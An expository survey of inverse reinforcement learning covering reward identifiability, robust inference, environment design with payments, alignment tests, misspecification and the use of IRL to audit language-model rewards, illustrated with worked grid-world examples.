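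The weights (−5, −6, −30) and (−1, −2, 10) are interchangeable in the grid with the mud when the discount factor is 0.9. However, an observer who plans with (−5, −6, −30) and a discount factor of 0.8 avoids the goal, because moving back and forth between plain cells forever is worth −25, while going from F to the goal is worth −29. If the true weights are (−1, −2, 10), avoiding the goal loses 12 in value when starting from F.

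The danger is greater if the reward can depend on the state that follows an action. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and −10 for the two outcomes have the same average as −10 and 10, so both pairs fit the same behaviour. In an environment where the first outcome has a probability of 90%, the action is worth 8 under the first pair and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward that fits the behaviour in one can give that action any average reward in the other. This particular problem does not arise if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

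Rolland and colleagues show that a softmax policy in a new environment can be predicted without the full reward if and only if a policy from that environment would not further narrow the set of possible rewards. They tested this in a 400-state grid where wind pushes the agent around. Because the wind is exogenous, no number of policies could identify the reward, but policies from four environments with different winds were enough to plan optimally for any other distribution of wind.

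Asking a person to compare short pieces of behaviour can reveal parts of the reward that observing actions cannot. Skalse and colleagues show that if the person makes more mistakes when the pieces are close in value, following a softmax with a known temperature, enough comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition, including the constant. This works because a single step can be compared with doing nothing. Error-free comparisons reveal less, since they show only which piece is better and not by how much.

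### Acting on an ambiguous reward

Skalse and colleagues' condition is all or nothing, so one slightly different reward can make the data insufficient. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead propose measuring the harm with the uninformativeness defined earlier, which is the worst-case loss after the observer has made its safest choice.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the difference with one state and three actions. The actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one possible reward, and 1 − Δ, 1 and 0 under the other. The best action differs, so the data are insufficient by the all-or-nothing standard, but always taking the first action loses at most Δ. They suggest that choosing evenly between the first two actions would be better. This is wrong for small Δ, because an even split loses 0.5 if the first reward is true. The safest choice is to take the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and the second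 otherwise, which limits the average loss to Δ/(1 + Δ). With Δ = 0.1, the probability is 91% and the loss is at most 0.091.

Choosing at random also helps in the wider grid with two muddy cells, where the observer could lose up to 3.08 by choosing the mud or 2.77 by choosing the detour. If it chooses the mud with probability 47%, its average loss is at most 1.46. No further query in the six-cell grid can lower this maximum, but one query at A in the wider grid would lower it to zero for an agent starting there. This fall in the worst-case loss measures the query's value to an observer that has no probabilities for the possible weights.

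The safest action for an observer can be one that the policy rejected. In the earlier example with two later outcomes, the policy took action a, so w₁ is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. Suppose the observer now has to act and cannot query the policy about the later choice. If it takes a, it may lose 1 by picking the wrong outcome, or 0.5 on average by picking an outcome at random. If it takes b, it loses at most 0.4, so b is safest. Lazzati and Metelli note that the safest estimate of a reward also need not be one of the possible rewards. Here, the safest estimate of w₁ is 0.5, which the policy's choice of a rules out.

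Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, predicts how much someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value between the two policies under the rewards that haven't been ruled out, and returns the midpoint. The worst-case error is half the gap between the two extremes. Both searches are convex problems, and they prove that the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the task.

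In one experiment, a simulated person named Alice valued a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm, Rob-ReL, had to predict how much she would prefer always steering right to always steering left on a road containing these objects. After six pieces of evidence, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82, about twice the true difference of 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward that fitted the evidence could have led to an error of 1.64. Because the range included both positive and negative values, the evidence did not show which policy Alice would prefer.

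## How much more can be learned by changing the environment?

An observer who has seen the whole policy in one environment can learn more by changing the environment and querying the agent again. Here, an environment is a decision process without its reward (the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor). Half-space constraints depend on feature counts, which depend on the transitions, so the agent can face choices in a new environment that it never faced in the old one.

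In the six-cell grid with the shaded cell, the detour showed only that the shaded weight was between −10 and −2.539, given a weight of −1 for white cells. If the observer adds eight white cells to the detour, the two routes tie at a shaded weight of −6.28, close to the middle of the range. One query at the top right then rules out about half of that range.

Payments have the same effect without rebuilding. Suppose the observer pays the agent 3.73 for each step on the shaded cell, and the agent adds this to its own reward. It then acts as if the shaded weight were 3.73 higher, so it moves left from the top right only if the true weight is at least −6.27. If the observer adjusts the payment after each answer, each query can halve the range of possible weights. Seven queries, all at the same cell, reduce the width of that range from 7.46 to 0.06.

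### Stay or gamble

Amin and Singh use binary search to find a separate unknown reward for every state. They shift and rescale the rewards so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. The shift doesn't change which policies are optimal, because their processes never end. Shifting and rescaling lose nothing that behaviour could reveal, since they prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when they are equal after this rescaling. The exception is a reward that is the same in every state, which can't be rescaled this way and makes every policy optimal.

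Suppose the observer already knows which states are best and worst. It builds an environment where the agent can never leave either of them. In any other state s, the agent can stay where it is, or it can gamble, which takes it to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. Staying forever is at least as good as gambling if

R(s)/(1 − γ) ≥ R(s) + γp/(1 − γ),

which simplifies to R(s) ≥ p for any discount factor γ above zero. The observer doesn't need to ask about the continuation. An agent that stays will face the same choice again, and an agent that gambles has no more choices to make.

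The observer starts with p = 1/2 and then always sets p to the middle of the remaining range. For a state with a reward of 0.37, the search goes as follows.

| p | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 = 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1/4 = 0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3/8 = 0.375 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5/16 = 0.3125 | stay | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 11/32 ≈ 0.3438 | stay | 0.3438 to 0.375 |
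| 23/64 ≈ 0.3594 | stay | 0.3594 to 0.375 |
| 47/128 ≈ 0.3672 | stay | 0.3672 to 0.375 |

Each answer halves the range, so after seven answers its width is (1/2)⁷ = 1/128. The midpoint, 0.3711, is off by at most 1/256.

### Many states in one query

The choice in one state has no effect on the choice in another, so the observer can give every state its own value of p and test them all in the same environment. If there are 100 states and the observer can see the whole policy, each query gives 98 answers. Seven queries measure all 98 intermediate rewards to within 1/128.

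Amin and Singh find the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. The observer puts the states in pairs and lets the agent stay in its state or switch to the other in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One whole-policy query decides all 50 pairs. The observer then pairs up the winners, and after seven rounds only the best state is left. The observer can also pair up the first-round losers in the same environments to find the worst state, which takes no extra queries.

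The whole procedure therefore takes 14 queries for 100 states. In general, the number of environments needed to find every normalised reward to within ε is

O(log|S| + log(1/ε)),

where O(·) means that the number grows no faster than a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets. Doubling the number of states adds about one round to the tournament, and halving ε adds one round of gambles.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that few observers can choose transitions so freely, and they also study an observer who must pick from a given set of environments. Their greedy method chooses the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards, whatever the policy does there. With about 4.6n environments, it is guaranteed to rule out at least 99% of the volume that the best strategy can guarantee ruling out with n. This guarantee is weak when there are many unknown rewards. With 100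 of them, a box of possible rewards can shrink to 1% of its original volume while every side keeps more than 95% of its length.

The greedy method did well when Amin and Singh tested it on 10×10 mazes in which the observer could choose only where to put the walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 in at least one cell. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 with greedy selection and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. Only the greedy method's error was small enough to distinguish a reward of 1 from no reward, even though the method compared only ten random mazes in each round.

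### Known rewards as a yardstick

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into an unknown part, θ, which is the same in every task, and a known part, R, which is specific to each task. For example, a driver who is parking wants to get into the space (R) and also wants to avoid boxing in the neighbouring cars (θ). The driver acts optimally for θ + R.

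If the observer can choose the tasks, it can replace the tournament with a binary search in every state at once. It picks a reference state and sets that state's reward to zero. In every other state, the agent can either stay or move to the reference state for good, and it stays only if θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero. The observer changes R(s) from task to task to narrow the range of possible values for θ(s). If each θ(s) is between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine all of them to within 1/128, however many states there are.

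The known rewards also reveal the scale of θ, which behaviour alone never does. Doubling θ without changing R would alter how the agent trades one off against the other. Amin and colleagues prove that the only change to θ that no task can reveal is adding the same constant to its value at every state.

Varying R reveals less if the environment stays fixed. In the grid with the mud, no payments would reveal the earlier change, which adds k to the weights for plain ground and mud and 10k to the weight for the goal. Amin and colleagues show that an observer in a fixed environment can recover all of θ only if the feature counts of the available policies vary in every direction. To find k, the observer would have to change how the process ends, for example by letting the agent stay at the goal and collect its reward at every step.

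#### Tasks the observer does not choose

Often the observer can't choose the tasks and has to act in each one on a person's behalf. The observer makes a mistake when its policy falls short by more than ε, and the person demonstrates the right policy only after a mistake. The observer tries to make few mistakes.

Amin and colleagues keep track of the possible values of θ with an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval. The observer plans as if θ were the ellipsoid's centre, c. Let x be the feature counts of its policy and x* those of the person's policy, both scaled so that their absolute values sum to at most 1. After a mistake,

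(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the observer's policy fell short, and

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because that policy was the best one under c.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The task reward cancels, and the result places θ on one side of a hyperplane through the centre. The observer discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. Each mistake therefore reduces the volume, but the margin ε ensures that a small region around the true θ always survives. With d unknown weights, each between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

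2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε).

For eight weights and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,012 mistakes. It is high because the new ellipsoid includes much of the discarded half, so each mistake is only guaranteed to reduce the volume by about 5%. If the observer kept the exact set of possible weights and planned with its centroid, the same argument with Grünbaum's theorem would give a bound of 104 mistakes, though the centroid is harder to compute.

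No method can do much better than that in the worst case. Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary can force a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). The adversary tests one weight at a time and sets the task reward so that, given what the observer knows, both actions are equally likely to be right.

An observer can make few mistakes without having learned θ. If the same task keeps arriving, the observer can copy the first demonstration each time and learn nothing more about θ.

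A person may be able to show only a single trajectory. Amin and colleagues have the person start from the state where the observer went wrong, since a trajectory from the task's usual starting point might never reach that state. One trajectory is a noisy estimate of x*, so the observer averages a batch of them before each cut, which raises the bound on mistakes by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

### Guess, pay and observe

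Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, use payments to change behaviour, and learn about the reward along the way. Their observer might be a teacher who wants a student to adopt better study habits, or a website that wants its users to contribute. It has a target policy in mind and a limited budget, and it can add payments to states but cannot impose fines. The method works as follows:

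1. Observe the agent's current policy and write down its constraints on the reward.
2. Guess a reward that satisfies all the constraints so far, and find affordable payments that would make an agent with that reward strictly prefer the target policy.
3. Offer the payments and observe the agent's new policy.
4. Stop if the agent follows the target policy. Otherwise add the constraints from the new policy, which apply to the agent's reward plus the payments, and return to step 2.

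If no guess satisfies the constraints in step 2, no affordable payments are sure to work, and the method reports failure.

Suppose the observer wants the agent in the six-cell grid to take the shortcut and finish. With white cells at −1, the agent will do this if the shaded weight plus the payment is between −2.539 and −0.1. The true weight is −4, but the observer knows only that it is between −10 and −2.539. It guesses the midpoint, −6.27, and offers 4.95 per step, which would bring that weight to the middle of the target range. The agent instead enters the shaded cell and stays there forever to collect the payments, so the true weight must be at least −5.05. The observer then guesses −3.79 and offers 2.48, and the agent takes the shortcut and finishes. The observer has achieved its goal, although it still knows only that the shaded weight is between −5.02 and −2.58.

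#### Why the method stops

The first offer would have worked for any weight between −7.49 and −5.05, so its failure ruled out that whole interval and not just the guess. The same holds with many states. Suppose the payments would make each target action better than its alternatives by at least ε for an agent with the guessed reward. Changing the reward in every state by less than

δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ)

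cannot then change the agent's choice. A failed offer therefore rules out a cube of rewards around the guess. Later guesses must lie outside it, and only finitely many such guesses fit into a bounded space.

This argument holds however the observer chooses its guesses, but the limit it gives is enormous. With ten states, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, there is room for more than 10²⁵ guesses. Guessing the centroid of the remaining rewards brings the bound down to about 128 rounds, because each failure then removes at least 37% of the volume. In general, this bound is proportional to |S| log(R_max/δ), where R_max is the largest absolute reward allowed. (The formula that Zhang and Parkes give would allow only 113 rounds here, because it uses R_max where it should use the full width of the range, 2R_max.)

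Shrinking the volume of the set of possible rewards does not guarantee that the true reward is nearly known, since the remaining set could be very thin but still long. Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, therefore loosen the constraints. After each failure, they keep a single half-space whose boundary passes right next to the rejected guess. A cube around the true reward then survives every cut, so the volume cannot become tiny before the method succeeds. Their guarantee requires the remaining set to be convex, and it covers only targets that the agent would still choose if its reward were slightly different.

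Averaging random samples instead of computing the exact centroid keeps the bound logarithmic with high probability, but still takes on the order of |S|⁶ operations per round, or about a trillion for 100 states. Zhang and Parkes therefore suggest a faster rule that solves one linear program per round. It chooses the guess and the payments together to maximize the smallest margin in any constraint. This keeps the guess away from the edges of the remaining set and means that a failed offer rules out a large region. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states, the rule needed about ten rounds on average, though it has no logarithmic guarantee.

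In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes consider an observer who wants the best behaviour its budget can buy, rather than a fixed target behaviour. This problem is NP-hard even when the observer knows the agent's reward. They simulated parents who offer a child small rewards for coming straight home from school instead of stopping at the park. The same kind of rule needed fewer than seven rounds on average with up to 16 states. Computation time was the bottleneck, since planning the payments for 20 states took four to seven minutes.

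#### What the method assumes

Zhang and Parkes make seven assumptions. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent's rewards lie within known limits. The agent plans optimally, the observer sees its whole policy, and payments are added to its reward. The agent's own reward doesn't change from one round to the next, and the agent doesn't try to influence later offers.

The last assumption is the easiest to doubt when the agent is a person. Someone who expects a better offer may turn down a payment they would otherwise accept. Zhang and Parkes report that a simple rule can still teach such an agent the target policy if the agent is patient enough and the budget allows it. That may satisfy an observer who only wants to change behaviour, but an observer who wants to learn the reward would be using these refusals to add false constraints on it.

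The method also works when the observer changes the transitions instead of offering payments. The observer calculates each new set of constraints from the changed transitions, and the agent's reward is still the only unknown. However, finding a change that would produce the target policy can be much harder, because value does not depend linearly on the transitions.

### Checking a reward in two environments

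An observer who only wants to check a policy against its own reward needs far fewer environments. Brown and colleagues use the same gambles, but skip the search because the observer already knows where each threshold should be. For every state except its own best and worst, the observer calculates

p_low = R(s) − ε(1 − γ)/2 and p_high = R(s) + ε(1 − γ)/2,

where R is its own reward on the scale from 0 to 1. It raises p_low to 0 or lowers p_high to 1 if they fall outside that scale. One environment uses p_low in every state, and the other uses p_high. The policy passes if it always stays in the first and always gambles in the second.

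Suppose ε is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.9. For a state worth 0.37 to the observer, the two gambles have p = 0.36 and p = 0.38. If the policy rejects the first and accepts the second, the state is worth between 0.36 and 0.38 to the agent. When this is true of every state, the two rewards differ by at most 0.01 per step, so any policy's values under the two rewards differ by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The agent's policy is at least as good as the observer's under the agent's reward, so under the observer's reward it can be worse by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is ε. This holds in any environment with the same states and discount factor, including ones the observer has never tested.

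Brown and colleagues also state the result for environments with different discount factors, but the margin depends on the discount factor. With a margin of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss could reach 2. The observer should therefore calculate the thresholds with the largest discount factor it expects the agent to face. The proof also divides by the difference between the agent's best and worst rewards, so the reward must vary between states. An agent that values all states equally is indifferent to every gamble and could pass by luck.

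A policy can fail the test and still be aligned. Suppose the agent's reward matches the observer's except in one state, which is worth 0.385 to the agent and 0.37 to the observer. The agent will reject the p = 0.38 gamble and fail the test. Yet in any environment with a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.015 in a single state can reduce the observer's return by at most 0.15, which is within the tolerance.

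### What a whole-policy query costs

The two-environment test takes the same number of whole-policy queries regardless of the number of states, but each query covers every state. With 100 states, an observer who can ask about only one state at a time needs 196 answers for the test. Learning all the rewards to within 1/128 takes 834 answers, 148 for the tournament and 686 for the gambles. The test still takes fewer answers than learning the rewards, but by a factor of about four rather than seven. With 10,000 states, the test would take almost 20,000 answers.

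Known features can make most of these queries unnecessary. In the grid with the mud, the observer needs to test only one cell of each terrain. At most three comparisons rank the terrains, and seven gambles then place plain ground on the scale from mud to the goal, where its true position is 1/12. The total is at most ten single-state answers, and it would be the same in a much larger grid with the same three terrains.

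The observer also has to build each environment. A person or an animal then needs time to learn how it works before their choices reveal anything about their goals, and a program that plans has to plan again. A trained controller that maps each state to a fixed action would act the same way in the new environment as in the old one, so querying it there would give no further evidence about its reward.

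## What happens when the policy is not optimal or the features are wrong?

The constraints so far assume that the policy acts optimally, or errs in a way the observer can describe, and that the observer's features cover everything the policy's reward depends on. If the policy errs in some other way, the observer may find that no weights fit the answers. If the features leave something out, the wrong weights may still fit every answer.

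### One mistaken action

Suppose an agent in the six-cell grid with the shaded cell has weights of −1 for white and −4 for shaded. It acts optimally in four cells, but at the bottom middle it moves up through the shaded cell instead of moving left. As shown earlier, only zero weights satisfy all of this policy's constraints. The observer would know that something was wrong, but not which action caused it.

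Slack variables let the observer carry on. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, credit Ratliff and colleagues with introducing them to the field in 2006. In a simple version, the observer gives each constraint its own allowance ξᵢ and solves

minimise ξ₁ + ξ₂ + …, subject to nᵢ·w ≥ −ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every constraint i.

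The observer also has to fix the scale of the weights, since zero weights need no slack at all.

With w₀ fixed at −1, this program returns w₁ = −1 and a total slack of 1.39, all of it at the top right, although the policy's mistake is at the bottom middle. An observer who planned with these weights would take the shortcut from the top right and lose 1.31 under the true weights. The true weights need a total slack of 3.57, because the mistake loses 2.70 at the bottom middle and also makes the move down from the top right look bad. Slack is safer when mistakes lose little value or when many correct answers outweigh them.

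### Tolerance for a near-optimal policy

A tolerance applies to the policy as a whole. Huang and colleagues keep every weight vector under which the expert's return is within ε of the best possible:

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε for every achievable μ,

where μ_E is the expert's vector of feature counts and μ is another policy's. There are far too many policies to list, so they test a candidate w by planning with it. If the resulting policy beats the expert's by more than ε, its feature counts supply a constraint that rules w out. Lazzati and Metelli define the same kind of set for an expert that falls short by at most t. The set is convex, so the observer can still use the methods for making the safest choice.

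Tolerating mistakes makes the inference less precise. Suppose the agent starts at the top right and w₀ is −1. If the agent makes no mistakes, an observer can conclude from its detour that the shaded weight is at most −2.54. With a tolerance of 0.5, the observer can conclude only that it is at most −1.98. For the agent that errs at the bottom middle, no weights fit until the tolerance reaches 1.12, and the first to fit is −2.54. The true weight of −4 fits only once the tolerance reaches 2.19, when every shaded weight from −4 to −0.02 fits.

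The effect of a fixed tolerance also depends on the scale of the weights. Dividing all the weights by ten divides the agent's shortfall by ten, so small enough weights satisfy the tolerance whatever the policy does. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of requiring the expert to achieve a given share of the best possible return. This removes the dependence on scale but makes sense only when returns are positive.

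Tolerance can change what the observer should do as well as what it believes. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an expert chooses the top route over the bottom one. The top route is worth 100 under one set of weights and 70 under another, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. With a tolerance of 25, both sets fit the expert's choice, and the safest plan is the bottom route, which guarantees 90. With no tolerance, only mixtures of the two sets that make the top route worth at least 90 would fit, so copying the expert would be safe, but any positive tolerance makes the bottom route the safest plan.

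### A missing feature

Now suppose the agent makes no mistakes, but there is broken glass on the shaded cell and the observer's features don't include glass. The agent's weights are −1 for white, −1.5 for shade and −2.5 for glass, so its reward for stepping on that cell is −4. The agent takes the detour, and all its actions fit the observer's model. The observer concludes that the weight for shade is at most −2.54, which rules out the true value of −1.5.

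More queries in the same grid can't reveal the error. If the agent followed a softmax policy and the observer knew its temperature, the estimate would converge to −4 and the observer would grow more confident in it. That estimate predicts the agent perfectly in this grid. But in an otherwise identical grid without glass, an observer who planned with −4 would take the detour, worth −4.10, even though the shortcut is worth −3.16.

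Querying the agent in that second grid may not help either. The agent now takes the shortcut, so the observer concludes that the weight for shade is at least −2.54. Only one ratio, w₁ = 2.539w₀, is consistent with both grids. This ratio is wrong, even though it appears to identify the weights up to scale. The observer could suspect an error because the ratio makes the two routes tie in both grids, which would be very unlikely if the model were right.

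Huang and colleagues' method can handle a feature that appears only in a new environment. The old constraints don't restrict its weight, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a worst-case planner will treat the feature with caution. But the observer must have the feature on its list, because the method can't discover one, such as glass, that the observer has never thought of.

### Goals and mistakes

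Tolerances and softmax noise are assumptions about how the policy goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could infer without such assumptions. They define a planner as whatever turns a reward into a policy, including any biases and errors. The observer knows the policy π and wants to find a planner p and a reward R with p(R) = π.

Every reward is compatible with π under some planner, because a planner may ignore its reward and always produce π. In the grid, weights of −1 and −4 with a planner that finds the best policy give the same behaviour as weights of 1 and 4 with a planner that finds the worst. The observer can resolve some other ambiguities by changing the environment, but this one remains in every environment. An observer that believed the second pair and tried to help would send the agent from the top right to stand on the shaded cell forever. Under the first pair,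 that is worth −37, while the detour is worth −4.10.

If the reward could be anything, then however cautious the observer's policy is, there is a reward under which the observer suffers at least half of the largest possible loss.

One might expect a preference for simple explanations to help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three absurd pairs:

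- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- the second pair with both signs reversed, so that the planner minimises a negated reward

Given any planner-reward pair that fits π, a short program can produce π by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can turn π into each of the three absurd pairs, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the correct pair also takes only a short program, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's goals from their opposite.

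The last step is to argue that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative reasons and call the result a conjecture. A correct planner would have to specify the strength of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds.

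Critics reply that this shows the correct pair is complex, but doesn't show that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If human behaviour comes from a planner acting on a reward, the shortest program for the policy may contain that pair. The absurd pairs would then have to contain it too and would be slightly longer. Critics add that, by the same reasoning, physicists could not separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, yet simplicity seems to work well for that task.

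The reply weakens the case about the absurd pairs more than the case about the reversed pair, because whether the reversed pair is shorter than the original depends on details of the programming language. The problem also differs from physics in that an observer can predict behaviour without dividing it into goals and errors, and needs the division only to serve the goals and correct the errors.

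Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about goals or rationality that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Even a modest one, such as that people usually do better than they would if they were trying to fail, excludes the reversed pair. They see promise in starting with a noisily rational planner and adjusting it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) does.

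A bias can even make the reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with two rewards whose relative size the observer wants to learn. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but this helps the observer only if it knows that the person is an optimist.

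### Which wrong models still give usable rewards?

Observers usually have to pick a model of behaviour that they know isn't exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate ask when the inferred reward is still usable. One test is whether it has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

The assumption of perfect optimality fails this test under any misspecification. An observer who makes it infers a reward under which the observed actions are optimal. If those actions are not optimal under the true reward, the two rewards have different optimal policies.

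The softmax model is more robust. Suppose an agent takes the best action 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, however bad they are. An observer who wrongly assumes a softmax with λ = 0.5, and allows a separate reward for every state and action, will infer that every mistake loses 0.5 ln 7, or 0.97, in value. With weights of −1 and −4, the true losses at the top right are 0.59 for moving up or right and 1.31 for moving left. The inferred losses are wrong, but the observer still recovers an optimal policy because the most frequent action is the best one. The observer would recover the wrong policy from a person who makes the same mistake most of the time.

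None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this to the ambiguities that remain even when the model is right. Suppose the true discount factor is γ but the observer assumes γ̂. For any potential Φ, the observer then believes that adding γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Under the true discount factor, this addition is ordinary shaping plus a bonus of (γ̂ − γ)Φ(s′) for entering state s′. The bonus can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be. Known features restrict the possible potentials, which limits the resulting error.

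Checking only whether the optimal policies match does not measure the size of an error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures it and shows that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, if a softmax policy with temperature λ takes an action once for every million times it takes the best one, the observer infers a gap of 13.8λ between their values. If the ratio is one in a billion, the gap is 20.7λ. A realistic number of queries would almost never distinguish the two policies, yet the second inferred gap is 50% larger.

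### Unknown transitions

Wrong transitions can mislead the observer even when the agent is optimal. Suppose the agent's weights are −1 and −2, and moving from the top right into the shaded cell works only half the time; otherwise the agent stays put. Trying the shortcut until it succeeds is worth −4.19, so the agent takes the detour, worth −4.10. An observer who thinks every move succeeds will conclude that the shaded weight is at most −2.54, which excludes the true weight of −2. With the right transitions, the upper bound would be −1.88.

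In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi study an observer that has to learn the transitions and the expert's policy together. It begins each episode at a fixed starting state, chooses its own actions, and sees what the expert would do only in the states it reaches. In their example, four paths lead to different objects. The expert may prefer treasure but recommend the path to a carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. The observer can't learn this from the recommendation alone, so it has to try the paths.

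Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps a bound C on the error in the reward of each state and action, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits. It then works out how much these errors could add up to over the rest of an episode:

E_h(s, a) = min{(H − h)R_max, C_h(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) max E_{h+1}(s′, a′)}.

Here h is the current step, H is the number of steps in an episode, R_max is the largest possible reward, and P̂ is the estimate of the transitions. The formula is the Q-value formula with uncertainty in place of reward. A greedy version of the algorithm plans a route that maximizes the total uncertainty along it.

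The full version differs by choosing the exploration policy that should leave the least uncertainty after the next batch of episodes, and by considering only uncertainty about policies that might still be optimal. Both versions stop when the largest remaining error at the starting state is at most ε/4.

The guarantee has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For every reward that truly fits the expert, the recovered set contains one whose optimal policies perform within ε of optimal. For every reward in the recovered set, there is a true candidate that it matches equally well. This takes at most on the order of

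H⁵R_max²|S||A|/ε²

samples, leaving out logarithmic factors. The bound is the same as for an observer that can sample any state at will. For six states, four actions, ten steps, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to 240 million. A second bound for the full version can be lower when the best action is clearly better than the others. Neither bound removes the ambiguity that remains when the observer knows the transitions exactly.

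The experiments needed far fewer samples, but Lindner and colleagues set a lenient target, which was to bring regret below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies. In the four-path environment, the full version needed 10,780 samples when it updated its plan every 50 episodes. When it updated every 200 episodes, it needed 16,160, little better than the 17,840 for random exploration. The greedy version needed 24,180, and an observer that could sample any state needed only 1,900. On small random problems and a grid world, the full version had no clear advantage.

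Lindner and colleagues left open how many samples any method needs at minimum and how to extend their approach to large state spaces. In 2023, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave a lower bound for observers that can sample any state. A year later, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* gave an exploration method whose sample requirement doesn't grow with the number of states, provided the transitions have a known linear structure. The method measures how well each reward fits the expert's behavior, because estimating the whole set of consistent rewards would take too many samples even with that structure.

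### A test in a driving simulator

In 2021, Brown and colleagues applied their alignment test beyond grid worlds, in a driving simulator with continuous states and actions. The human could not write down a reward, and the queries asked for a preference between two trajectories rather than an action in a state. The method first chooses questions for the human by expected information gain. It then turns the answers into a test by removing repeated questions, questions where the two trajectories differ in value by less than ε, and redundant constraints. A robot passes if it shares the human's preference on every remaining question.

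With simulated humans, the best tests classified 100% of the robots' rewards correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the human had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers brought little improvement. The experiment counted a reward as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human on all the sufficiently clear questions in a pool of more than 1,000. The test questions came from the same process, so perfect accuracy shows that a few questions can replace many similar ones, but it is weaker evidence about how a robot would drive.

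In a pilot study with the authors' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72% on a roughly balanced set of rewards, where guessing would score about 50%. Raising ε at first removed questions that the authors had answered inconsistently, so fewer aligned rewards failed. Beyond about 1.0, the number of misaligned rewards that passed grew by more than the number of aligned rewards that failed shrank. The labels were also rough, because the authors looked at one optimal trajectory for each reward and called the reward aligned if the driving looked reasonable. They describe this procedure as unjustified because it ignores states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

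Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the human's and the robot's rewards are both weighted sums of the same features. They argue that robots can sometimes detect when existing features don't explain a person's input, and that an approximate match may still produce a useful test. The pilot gives some support to the last point, since people judged the driving from what they saw on a screen. But the pilot can't separate the effect of missing features from that of inconsistent answers or poor labels.

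### Rewards inferred from language models

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models and found inconsistencies in their preferences. *The Alignment Auditor*, by five of the same researchers, criticises such work for estimating a reward without resolving the ambiguity. The table compares the set-up of *The Alignment Auditor* with those of *IR³* and *Beyond Imitation* (2025). *Beyond Imitation* derives a reward for every token, or piece of text, from a model trained to copy examples.

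| Work | State | Action | Features | Chosen queries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alignment Auditor* | prompt | whole completion | averaged text embeddings | no, five equal batches |
| *IR³* | prompt | whole response | learned by a neural network | no, paired responses |
| *Beyond Imitation* | text so far | next token | no separate list | no, uses the trained model |

If a whole completion is treated as one action, nothing follows it, so the problem of the continuation disappears. *The Alignment Auditor* generates one completion from a model trained to avoid toxic text and another from the same model before that training, then assumes that the trained model's reward is higher for its own completion. Each pair gives a soft constraint on the difference between the two completions' features. Features the two completions share cancel out, so the result describes what the training changed rather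 than the model's whole reward.

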